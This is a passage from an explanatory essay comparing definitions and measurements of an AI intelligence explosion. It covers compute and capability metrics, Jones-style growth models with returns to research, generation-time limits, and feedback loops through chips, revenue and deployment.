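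A time horizon is easier to understand. It is how long a human expert needs for the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems could complete AI research tasks lasting seconds in 2023 and hours or days in 2026. Nearly all of this progress came at the end if it is measured in hours, but it was spread much more evenly if it is measured in doublings. Going from 30 seconds to eight hours takes about ten doublings, and the first five only reach 16 minutes.

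Even doublings may not be equal steps in ability. A system that can manage a one-month project might need few new skills to manage a two-month one, while going from one minute to two might have been harder. Time horizons could then double faster and faster even if the underlying research did not speed up. A system that could finish a task of any length would have an infinite time horizon, even though its abilities were finite.

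The online critique of OpenAI's threshold proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be a level of capability rather than a speed of progress, so it needs no baseline. For a reliable result, the evaluators would still need enough tasks that take experts about two months each. The threshold also wouldn't show whether a system reached that level through ten years of steady work or six months of explosive progress.

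Each of the three measures is useful for a different purpose. Effective compute on a logarithmic scale is best for working out causes, while the ECI is better for comparing the pace of capabilities across companies. Time horizons suit questions about which jobs AI can take on. A claim that progress has doubled is much stronger if it holds on more than one measure.

### When money causes the speed-up

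A definition based only on speed would count accelerations that have little to do with AI doing AI research. In Anthropic's example, software and training compute each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9 times. Suppose the company raises a huge amount of money and increases its training compute 27-fold, while its methods still improve threefold. Effective compute then grows 27 × 3 = 81 times, which is double the normal rate, since 81 is 9 × 9, even if AI did none of the research. Human researchers could produce a similar jump by discovering a much better kind of model. Progress on benchmarks also sped up in 2024, when AI systems were far less useful in research than they are now.

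Most versions of the speed definition therefore also specify a cause. Chan and colleagues require the acceleration to be "AI-driven". Anthropic asks whether automated research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. This low standard of proof makes sense for a safety policy, where waiting for certainty could be dangerous, but it is too weak to establish that an intelligence explosion has occurred.

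AI can also drive progress without any visible acceleration. Suppose training compute stops growing, and AI raises the yearly gain in software efficiency from threefold to ninefold. Effective compute still grows ninefold a year, just as before. Without AI's help it would only have tripled, so progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. The *AI 2027* multiplier would be 2, but Anthropic's threshold would not be met, because the company also requires progress at twice its fastest past rate.

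A serious argument for ignoring the cause anyway is that society has to cope with the speed whatever produces it. Chan and colleagues warn that faster progress leaves less time to prevent harm and to adapt, especially where threats can speed up more than defences. For example, AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. If a vaccination campaign takes a year and the pace of AI progress doubles, two years' worth of new capabilities will arrive before the campaign ends, whether chips or automated researchers caused the doubling.

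This is a good reason for governments to monitor the overall pace of progress, but a weaker reason to drop the cause from the definition, because the cause affects what is likely to happen next. A company that doubled its pace through chips alone would have to increase its compute 27-fold again the following year, or 729-fold over two years, and would soon run short of money, electricity or factories. If AI caused the doubling, each new model might help produce the next one faster. Anthropic accounts for this in its threshold by requiring that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

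The cause also affects what governments can see and which risks they face. A 27-fold expansion in computing power would be hard to hide, but Chan and colleagues point out that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. They also warn that people who do less of the research may lose the chance, and eventually the skill, to find and fix problems. That risk comes from handing over the work, so it would remain even if progress were slow.

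The argument from coping also has a difficulty, because faster AI progress need not change society equally fast. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because physical experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. A company could double its rate of progress on the ECI while keeping its strongest models in internal testing. Anyone mainly concerned with how long society has to adapt would also need to measure how quickly new capabilities reach the people who will use or misuse them.

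## Defining an intelligence explosion by a feedback loop that sustains itself

Some researchers care less about how fast AI progresses than about whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner without outside help.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it in so many ways. They instead ask whether AI development shows *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities even if human labour, training compute and every other outside input stop growing.

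The definition holds these inputs constant but doesn't remove them, so it doesn't require full automation. A company with 1,000 researchers could meet it while all 1,000 still had work to do, as long as progress would keep accelerating without any new ones. A fully automated company would still fail to meet it if ideas became harder to find too quickly.

Chan and colleagues consider self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion. They don't say that it is sufficient, and the mathematics gives good reason to be cautious about assuming that it is.

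### The growth model

The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity across an economy. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

*dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the software. One way to measure it is by efficiency, so that *A* doubles when the same result takes half as much compute. *dA/dt* is how fast *A* is rising at a given moment, and *E* is the effective amount of research labour.

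The exponent *λ* (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. If it is lower, doubling the researchers less than doubles the speed, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software gets better.

Acceleration depends on the growth rate, which is the percentage by which *A* rises each month. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives

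*growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β*

If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as the software improves. When *β* is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate. Something similar happens in most research. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required more and more research effort.

Full automation changes where the extra researchers come from. If AI systems do all the research, better software also provides more research labour, so that

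*E = kA*

where *k* is a constant. Chan and colleagues give two reasons for this step. If better software makes AI systems cheaper to run, a company can run proportionally more of them on the same chips. If it makes training more efficient instead, the company gets more capable systems rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, though they admit that this is "potentially questionable". Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also makes research labour proportional to the level of software and holds compute constant.

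Replacing *E* with *kA* gives

*growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β)*

Each doubling of *A* now has two opposite effects. It doubles research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if *λ* is larger than *β*. Researchers usually write this condition with a single number, the returns to research effort:

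*r = λ ÷ β*

When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates. When *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the software improves by the same percentage every month. When *r* is below 1, AI systems still improve their successors, but by a smaller percentage each month.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this reasoning in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that such an explosion is possible. Their argument requires only that better software add researchers faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find, so it can hold even if AI research is no easier than other research.

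Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition as the sum of the effects of two loops. In the first, better software directly affects how easy the next improvement is to find. This loop is too weak to sustain acceleration in any field they cite. In the second, which they call the *core feedback loop*, better software makes AI systems better researchers. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in *A* raises *dA/dt* by more than 1% through both loops combined.

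### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues' figure of about a year and a half for the pace to rise tenfold comes from a worked example based on estimates in Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Averaged over three fields of AI, the estimates are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *λ* − *β* is 0.39. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

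The example assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double training efficiency. The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, *A* has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up the times:

*4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

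Software would by then be 512 times as good as at the start, at least by this measure.

The infinite sum is 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into the two months after progress reaches the tenfold pace. The tenth doubling takes about 12 days and the thirtieth little more than an hour, which is far too short to train and test a new system. The model must therefore fail before the nineteenth month. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

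The 17 months also depend on the separate values of *λ* and *β*, because *r* determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. A *λ* of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers *more* than doubles the speed of improvement, which is odd. As Ord describes Jones's model, *λ* is at most 1. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, *β* would be about 0.72. Each doubling would then take 82% as long as the last, and the pace would take about 23 months to increase tenfold, rather than 17.

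Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore not sufficient for an explosion, since it can be too slow to compress years of progress into months. If *λ* were 1.01 and *β* were 1, the loop would sustain itself, but the pace would take about 49 years to rise tenfold. *A* would have to double more than 330 times along the way, and physical limits would surely stop the growth first.

The example is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and full automation could itself bring a large jump. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

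### Four patterns of progress

The table compares a self-sustaining loop with three other ways software might improve. All four begin with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Pattern | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Months to reach 16 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| One-off step | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 11.3 |
| Fading loop | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 25.2 |
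| Self-sustaining loop | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 12.5 |

The one-off step might come from a tool that makes all research twice as fast and then stops improving. In the fading loop, AI systems do all the research, but *r* is only about 0.7, so the same mechanism produces ever slower growth. The example of the self-sustaining loop comes from Chan and colleagues.

The patterns are identical through the first doubling, so an observer can't yet tell them apart. After the second, both the one-off step and the self-sustaining loop show clear acceleration. The step is ahead at first, and the loop overtakes it only between the fifth and sixth doublings, more than a year after the start. The useful evidence is whether the third doubling takes less time than the second, and then whether the fourth takes less time than the third.

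Real measurements are not precise enough to show this quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate is based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and the interval is wide for an average over eleven years of data. In the table, the second doubling takes between 2.25 and 5.5 months, and an observer would have only a few months of data to tell these values apart.

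A one-off speedup can also happen gradually. If a company's staff take a year to adopt a new tool, its doubling times might be 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, as in the self-sustaining loop, and then settle at 2.25. Nobody could tell the two apart from the first three doublings, however precisely they were measured.

The loop might also sustain itself for a while and then weaken. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect AI to cause some of them, because it will help with some parts of model training more than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Progress could accelerate while AI made such gains and slow down once they were used up.

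The definition is also hard to apply because it depends on what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, and AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips. A company whose feedback loop was fading could still double its software every 4.5 months for years by adding researchers fast enough to compensate. With slightly more hiring, its progress would appear to accelerate. To find out whether the loop sustains itself, an observer would have to estimate what the company would have achieved without the new inputs.

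People who define an explosion by speed could object that a fading loop may matter just as much. Suppose full automation immediately makes research ten times as fast, so the first doubling takes 0.45 months, and each later doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The company would still double its software more than nine times in a year, compared with fewer than three times at the old pace. That is over three years of progress in one year, even though the growth rate falls throughout. Ord similarly warns that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring many of the same dangers as an explosion.

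This is a good argument against watching only for self-sustaining acceleration. But a fading loop and a self-sustaining one lead to different forecasts. In the second year, the company with the fading loop would achieve only about three more doublings, close to its old pace, while a company with a self-sustaining loop would still be speeding up unless *r* had fallen.

### Estimates of the returns to research

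Whether a fully automated loop would fade depends on *r*, which Ho and Whitfill explain as the number of times output doubles when research input doubles once. If doubling research input makes software twice as efficient, *r* is 1, and if it makes software four times as efficient, *r* is 2. The evidence on *r* comes from periods when people did the research.

They estimated *r* for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

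Other estimates are similarly uncertain. In Tadepalli's comparison, Eth and Davidson's range is 1 to 4, while the Forethought simulation uses 1.2 for computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The lowest central value is 0.83, for computer chess, but its range of 0.53 to 1.12 includes values above the threshold.

Counting papers measures research effort poorly because ideas move between fields. Modern language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network, and that technique owes much to work on computer vision. A count of language papers leaves such work out. Ho and Whitfill think this may make their estimates of *r* too low. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort in companies, so including it would mean that the same progress came from a smaller increase in research.

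The growth of computing power probably has the opposite effect. Researchers made software improvements while training runs were also growing rapidly, and some of those improvements only work well at large scale. An estimate that attributes all the gains to research would then be too high for a loop in which the stock of chips stays constant. Chan and colleagues also mention that most estimates leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, such as better ways of using tools, which makes them too low.

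The measure of output is weak too. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for software efficiency in each field, so they assumed that progress had been constant. They note that progress may have accelerated with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The available estimates also measure *training* efficiency, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on how efficiently AI systems run. Nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for the two kinds of efficiency.

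Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method that doesn't rely on papers. They divided the growth of software efficiency by the growth of OpenAI's research inputs from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded annual rates, their figures are 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for spending on compute and 0.85 for staff. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, the inputs grew at about 1.15, so *r* is about 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out research done elsewhere, the same flaw that may bias the first method downwards. Under a simple assumption about scarce compute for experiments, Ho and Whitfill have to divide all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1.

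The model also may not apply at the speeds of an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which research inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas the automated workforce in an explosion would grow by orders of magnitude. The model sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so in it infinitely many AI researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

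It is also unclear whether more workers can replace better ones. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. If intelligence matters much more in research than the number of workers, *r* could be higher than the estimates suggest. But if *A* is supposed to measure intelligence rather than efficiency, it has plausibly grown more slowly than effective compute, which would make *r* lower.

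The estimates therefore make a self-sustaining loop plausible, but they can't show that one would happen. Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data would add little, and they recommend experiments. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how many improvements each team finds.

### How strong the loop is now

Estimates of *r* concern a future in which AI does all the research. For the present, when people and AI systems share the research, Cunningham and colleagues also offer a rough test that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

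Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the ECI by an estimated 4.5 points. If doubling research effort doubles efficiency once, as is assumed to have happened historically, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make AI systems useful enough to at least double research effort. That requires roughly 15% more research effort for each ECI point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this test, the loop at Anthropic would have been self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

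The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

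However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. A small improvement could save much more work in a system that runs whole experiments than in one that only finishes lines of code. The average could be below the threshold even if the most recent gains were close to it. Newer models have also come out since the calculation. In a note on the paper, METR researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

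The test has an advantage over waiting for full automation because a company could apply it to every new model. The company would need to know how much more research its staff achieve with the new model than with the old one, which it could measure directly in a trial that assigned the two models at random. The result would still depend on the other two estimates. For example, the threshold would be above 15% if doubling research effort less than doubled efficiency.

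### Growth that never reaches infinity

A company has to design, train and test an AI system before using it. The growth model omits this delay and assumes that improvement is continuous, with every small gain in software going straight back into research. In his August 2026 paper, Ord shows that the delay, or generation time, largely determines how explosive the growth can become.

Suppose a company's AI has an ability of 1 on some scale, and each new generation adds the square of the current level. If each generation takes six months, ability rises from 1 to 1 + 1 = 2, then to 2 + 4 = 6 and then to 6 + 36 = 42. After two years it reaches 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth. If the same gains fed back continuously, however, ability would become infinite after only six months. With six-month steps, ability stays finite, because only a finite number of generations fit before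 any date and each adds a finite amount.

A curve that rises to infinity at a particular date has a *vertical asymptote* there. To reach one, the loop would have to run infinitely many times before that date. The generation time would therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough that all the generations together took a finite time.

Ord illustrates this with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI systems work on making faster chips, and they run on those chips. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total approaches four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Ord proves that adding a fixed amount of ability in each generation, instead of doubling it, would also be enough, as long as the generations became shorter quickly enough.

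Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose a company always takes six months to build the next system. If one generation doubles ability, the doubling time is six months. If the next multiplies ability by four, the doubling time falls to three months, and if the one after that multiplies it by eight, it falls to two months. The doubling time shrinks, as it does in a self-sustaining loop, but each generation still takes six months. Growth is therefore faster than exponential but doesn't approach a vertical asymptote.

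Ord finds that even without a delay, growth can be faster than exponential and still remain finite at every date. Suppose that AI researchers learn from one another's work, so each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. If each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, the exponent itself grows exponentially, but ability remains finite at every date. Continuous models produce this kind of growth only in a narrow range of cases, but once each generation takes some minimum time, all growth that is faster than exponential is of this kind.

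Cunningham and colleagues' strict definition of an intelligence explosion requires capabilities to become infinite in finite time. In the simple growth model, an *r* that stays above 1 produces both this result and self-sustaining acceleration, so the two definitions agree. But if each AI generation takes some minimum time, progress could accelerate for years and never meet the strict definition. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore the more useful test for real AI development.

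Ord thinks generation times are particularly likely to reach a minimum. A company can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but a better main training run takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. Gains from the fastest of these loops would probably run out quickly if nothing else improved.

An explosion might then go through four phases. At first, progress is exponential at the speed of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. When the generation time can't fall any further, progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some limit. On this account, only the second phase is self-sustaining acceleration, though most of the change in pace could happen during it.

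Ord also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a vertical asymptote without strong assumptions, because whether growth would reach one depends on the whole future course of the loop. Suppose some measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. The standard model would suggest a vertical asymptote, but a growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month never leads to one. Ord still counts a growth rate that rises with ability as evidence for an explosion. He recommends tracking generation times as well, because they show how much further the loop could speed up.

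### Efficiency gains and capability gains

The simple model represents all software progress with one number, *A*, so in that model a thousand mediocre AI researchers could substitute for one brilliant one. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper replaces *A* with two measures of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI systems can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much work they get done on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

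Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, defines a software-driven explosion much as Chan and colleagues do, as acceleration that sustains itself with fixed compute and a fixed number of human researchers. In his model, AI efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI systems can do more kinds of work, but the company can't run any more of them, so it has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

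Each kind of progress therefore has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1. The efficiency version divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown at a continuously compounded rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5 times) and research staff at 0.86 (about 2.4 times). This gives an *r* of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

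No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers capability from METR's time horizons. These have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling makes AI able to do about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. This gives a value of 3.45 for the capability version of *r*.

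| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulations in which Tadepalli varied the inputs within plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on a model that leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The finding that efficiency is the weaker condition is more robust, because efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations.

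That finding is surprising because public discussion tends to focus on what AI systems can do. If Tadepalli is right, counting automated tasks would not show whether a company's acceleration will last. The company could automate one research task after another and still see its acceleration fade because the cost of running its systems was not falling fast enough.

The model also allows an explosion without full automation. Progress can accelerate while AI's share of the tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it, as long as the share left to people shrinks fast enough. The earlier calculation with Amdahl's law gave a fixed limit because it held that share constant.

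Tadepalli's distinction is somewhat blurred because his capability measure only counts tasks that people can already do. An AI system that chose research directions better than any human would count as more efficient at that task. He acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. The conversion from time horizons also assumes that an AI system can do every task below a certain length and none above it, whereas real systems fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

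The main uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all his other inputs together. The estimates he combines differ by more than a factor of ten. One is 1.17 a year, based on the falling price of answering graduate-level science questions with openly available models. Another is 0.09 and includes only training improvements that work equally well at every scale. With research effort growing at 0.86, the first gives an efficiency *r* of about 1.4 and the second about 0.1.

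## Whether chips, data centres and deployment must be part of the loop

Models of a software-driven explosion hold the stock of chips constant, but AI companies keep buying more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power doubles every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. AI systems contribute to this growth because customers pay to use them and the companies spend the money on chips. Customers also generate data and give models problems that no benchmark contains. A definition that covers only software research leaves out all of these contributions, and would still do so if AI designed the chips, built the factories and earned the money to pay for them.

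The risk of a broader definition is that it might cover any booming industry that reinvests its income.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and colleagues describe three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. The software loop is the one described so far. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them), so that the same factories can produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips by mining the materials and building and running the factories.

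| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI would take over | All research at AI companies | All research at chip companies | All labour for building and running chip factories |
| Main delay | About three months to train a new model | Months to fit new technology into factories, then many months to print chips | Years to build a factory |
| Room for growth in effective compute | About a trillionfold | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold on Earth |
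| Chance that this loop alone accelerates | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Chance that it accelerates together with the loops to its left | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Software progress is limited by the minimum computation that learning requires. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI as capable as a top human expert takes about 10^29 calculations to train, while a human learns with about 10^24. Matching human learning would be a 100,000-fold gain, and they guess that a further ten-million-fold gain is possible. Chip technology is bounded by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics allows for ordinary computation. Chips of today's kind could improve perhaps a hundredfold, and new kinds could bring the total gain to a millionfold. Chip production depends on the energy available to run the chips. Collecting all the sun's output from space would allow a further billionfold increase.

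Although chip production is the slowest loop, it has the best chance of accelerating because it depends least on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, provided that raw materials don't become much harder to extract. Chip research has also had high returns, with each past doubling of research inputs producing roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Davidson and colleagues expect lower returns in future, because those inputs included equipment as well as thinking and because chips are now closer to their limits.

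The percentages are rough judgements from March 2025, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Even so, they show why the choice of definition matters. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, the software and chip technology loops both fade, and AI and robots then expand chip production. The resulting AI progress is at first no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, but effective compute eventually doubles within months. A software-only definition would not count this as an intelligence explosion, even though AI would be doing all the work and progress would become extremely fast.

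### How weak loops combine

Tom Davidson and three economists later modelled such combinations mathematically in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They treat the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software lets a company run more AI workers on the same chips. Some of those workers can design better chips, which can run still more workers, and some of these can improve the software further.

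A simplified case with invented numbers shows how two loops that would each fade can accelerate together. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, and a fixed share of them works on each. Doubling the researchers produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance, which are the returns to research effort, *r*, in the two sectors. If chips stay the same, each doubling of researchers leads to only 0.7 of another doubling, so the software loop fades. If software stays the same, the chip loop fades even faster. But the two gains multiply, so together they produce 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 doublings of researchers, and progress accelerates because this sum is above 1.

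The full model also includes a money loop, in which AI raises economic output and people can invest part of the extra income in more chips, which run more AI workers. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the research and money loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Whether they do depends on labour's present share of the economy, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology, and how many tasks AI performs in each sector.

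*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, reports that automating only 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. By this measure, a definition that leaves out chip research omits one of the most powerful parts of the loop.

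Under Amdahl's law, making 13% of the work instantaneous speeds up the whole by at most 15%. The threshold can still be as low as 13%, partly because reinvestment repeats the gain many times and partly because the calculation assumes that plentiful output from automated tasks can always make up for scarce output from human ones. If it can't, each additional AI worker adds less and growth trails off, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, so 13% is better read as the threshold in an economy without them.

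As in the simpler growth model, an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to explode. But in one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years. This simulation, too, leaves out the bottlenecks, and it models economic output, which might grow much faster or slower than the abilities of AI systems.

### Revenue and ordinary investment

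Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition that applies to a single AI company as well as to a whole economy:

*software loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1*

Each term is the strength of one loop, calculated by multiplying the percentage responses of each step to the one before. Suppose that 10% better AI raises a company's revenue by 6%, and that 10% more training compute and data makes its AI 5% better. The strength of the second loop is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the company's software loop has a strength of 0.8, the two loops together exceed the threshold, though neither does alone.

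In the second loop, a better model could earn more money, which would buy more chips for a still better model. This could happen even if AI did none of the research. Phone makers have reinvested their revenue in better phones for years, and that isn't considered an explosion. Reinvestment alone, however large, is therefore not enough to make an intelligence explosion.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He estimated that AI's direct effect on research was much smaller. It had made researchers perhaps 1.6 times as productive, which would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

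But the loop from revenue to chips is incomplete. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies' budgets come mostly from outside investors, who are paying for what they expect AI to earn later. More money also doesn't immediately produce more chips. Todd reports that the price of renting chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months, so at least some of the extra spending was raising the price of existing chips. Data centres also need local consent, and opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

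One way to separate feedback from ordinary investment is to estimate how many chips a company would have bought if its AI had stopped improving a year earlier. It might still have bought some because new customers discovered the old model or investors remained optimistic, and those chips are ordinary investment. Any further chips, which the company could afford only because its AI improved, are part of the feedback. If people rather than AI made the improvement, there is still a loop, but AI's part in it is to earn money for human researchers to spend, so "AI-driven" is a loose description.

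In the basic model in Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), more compute or spending can speed up progress without affecting whether each improvement leads to a larger one. A spending boom is then evidence only of speed, because the model treats spending as an outside input. If spending rises because AI has improved, it belongs inside the loop, and the same boom can help make the loop self-sustaining. The two models differ on whether spending is part of the system, and measuring the boom cannot settle that question.

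### Whether general ability needs wide deployment

Deployment may matter as a source of practice, apart from any money it brings in. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a company could automate all its AI research and still fail to produce an AI that is superhuman at most things. AI systems get good at what they can practise, he says, and for most work the practice problems exist only outside the data centre. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI would keep raising its test scores without getting much better at the work the tests are supposed to represent.

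In Reed's view, the internet contains descriptions of most jobs and advice about them, but no record of the steps people took. He compares using such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He considers programming an exception because its written record is the program itself.

Reed argues that learning to manage with much less data wouldn't help AI if the relevant data doesn't exist. He also doesn't think AI researchers could simulate it, because they couldn't tell whether success in the simulation was real. As evidence, he cites SWE-bench, a programming benchmark on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that some information, such as what customers will prefer, doesn't exist until people make their choices. Reed concludes that even a perfect simulator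 couldn't supply this information in advance.

Reed's argument is a good case for expecting uneven progress, but it applies least to AI research. An AI company has its own code, its own experiments and a large supply of real research problems, and can see whether a new training method works. Its research could therefore accelerate sharply even if Reed is right about everything else. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to feed back for the software loop to accelerate. Whether that would count as an intelligence explosion depends on whether "AI progress" means progress at building AI or progress at most things people do.

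Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, agrees that AI has to learn from real work, but he thinks this learning might make a model superintelligent with no further progress in algorithms. Current models mostly don't improve at a job by doing it. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all office work), Patel (2025) imagines models that could. Copies of one model would take jobs throughout the economy and combine what they learned, so together they would be learning every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

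Patel's scenario is a problem for every definition based on AI research, because it doesn't require humans or machines to do any. AI would still be the main cause of the improvement, since the copies would do the work and the learning. An explosion that needs deployment could still be fast, because a company could put millions of copies to work within weeks if customers wanted them.

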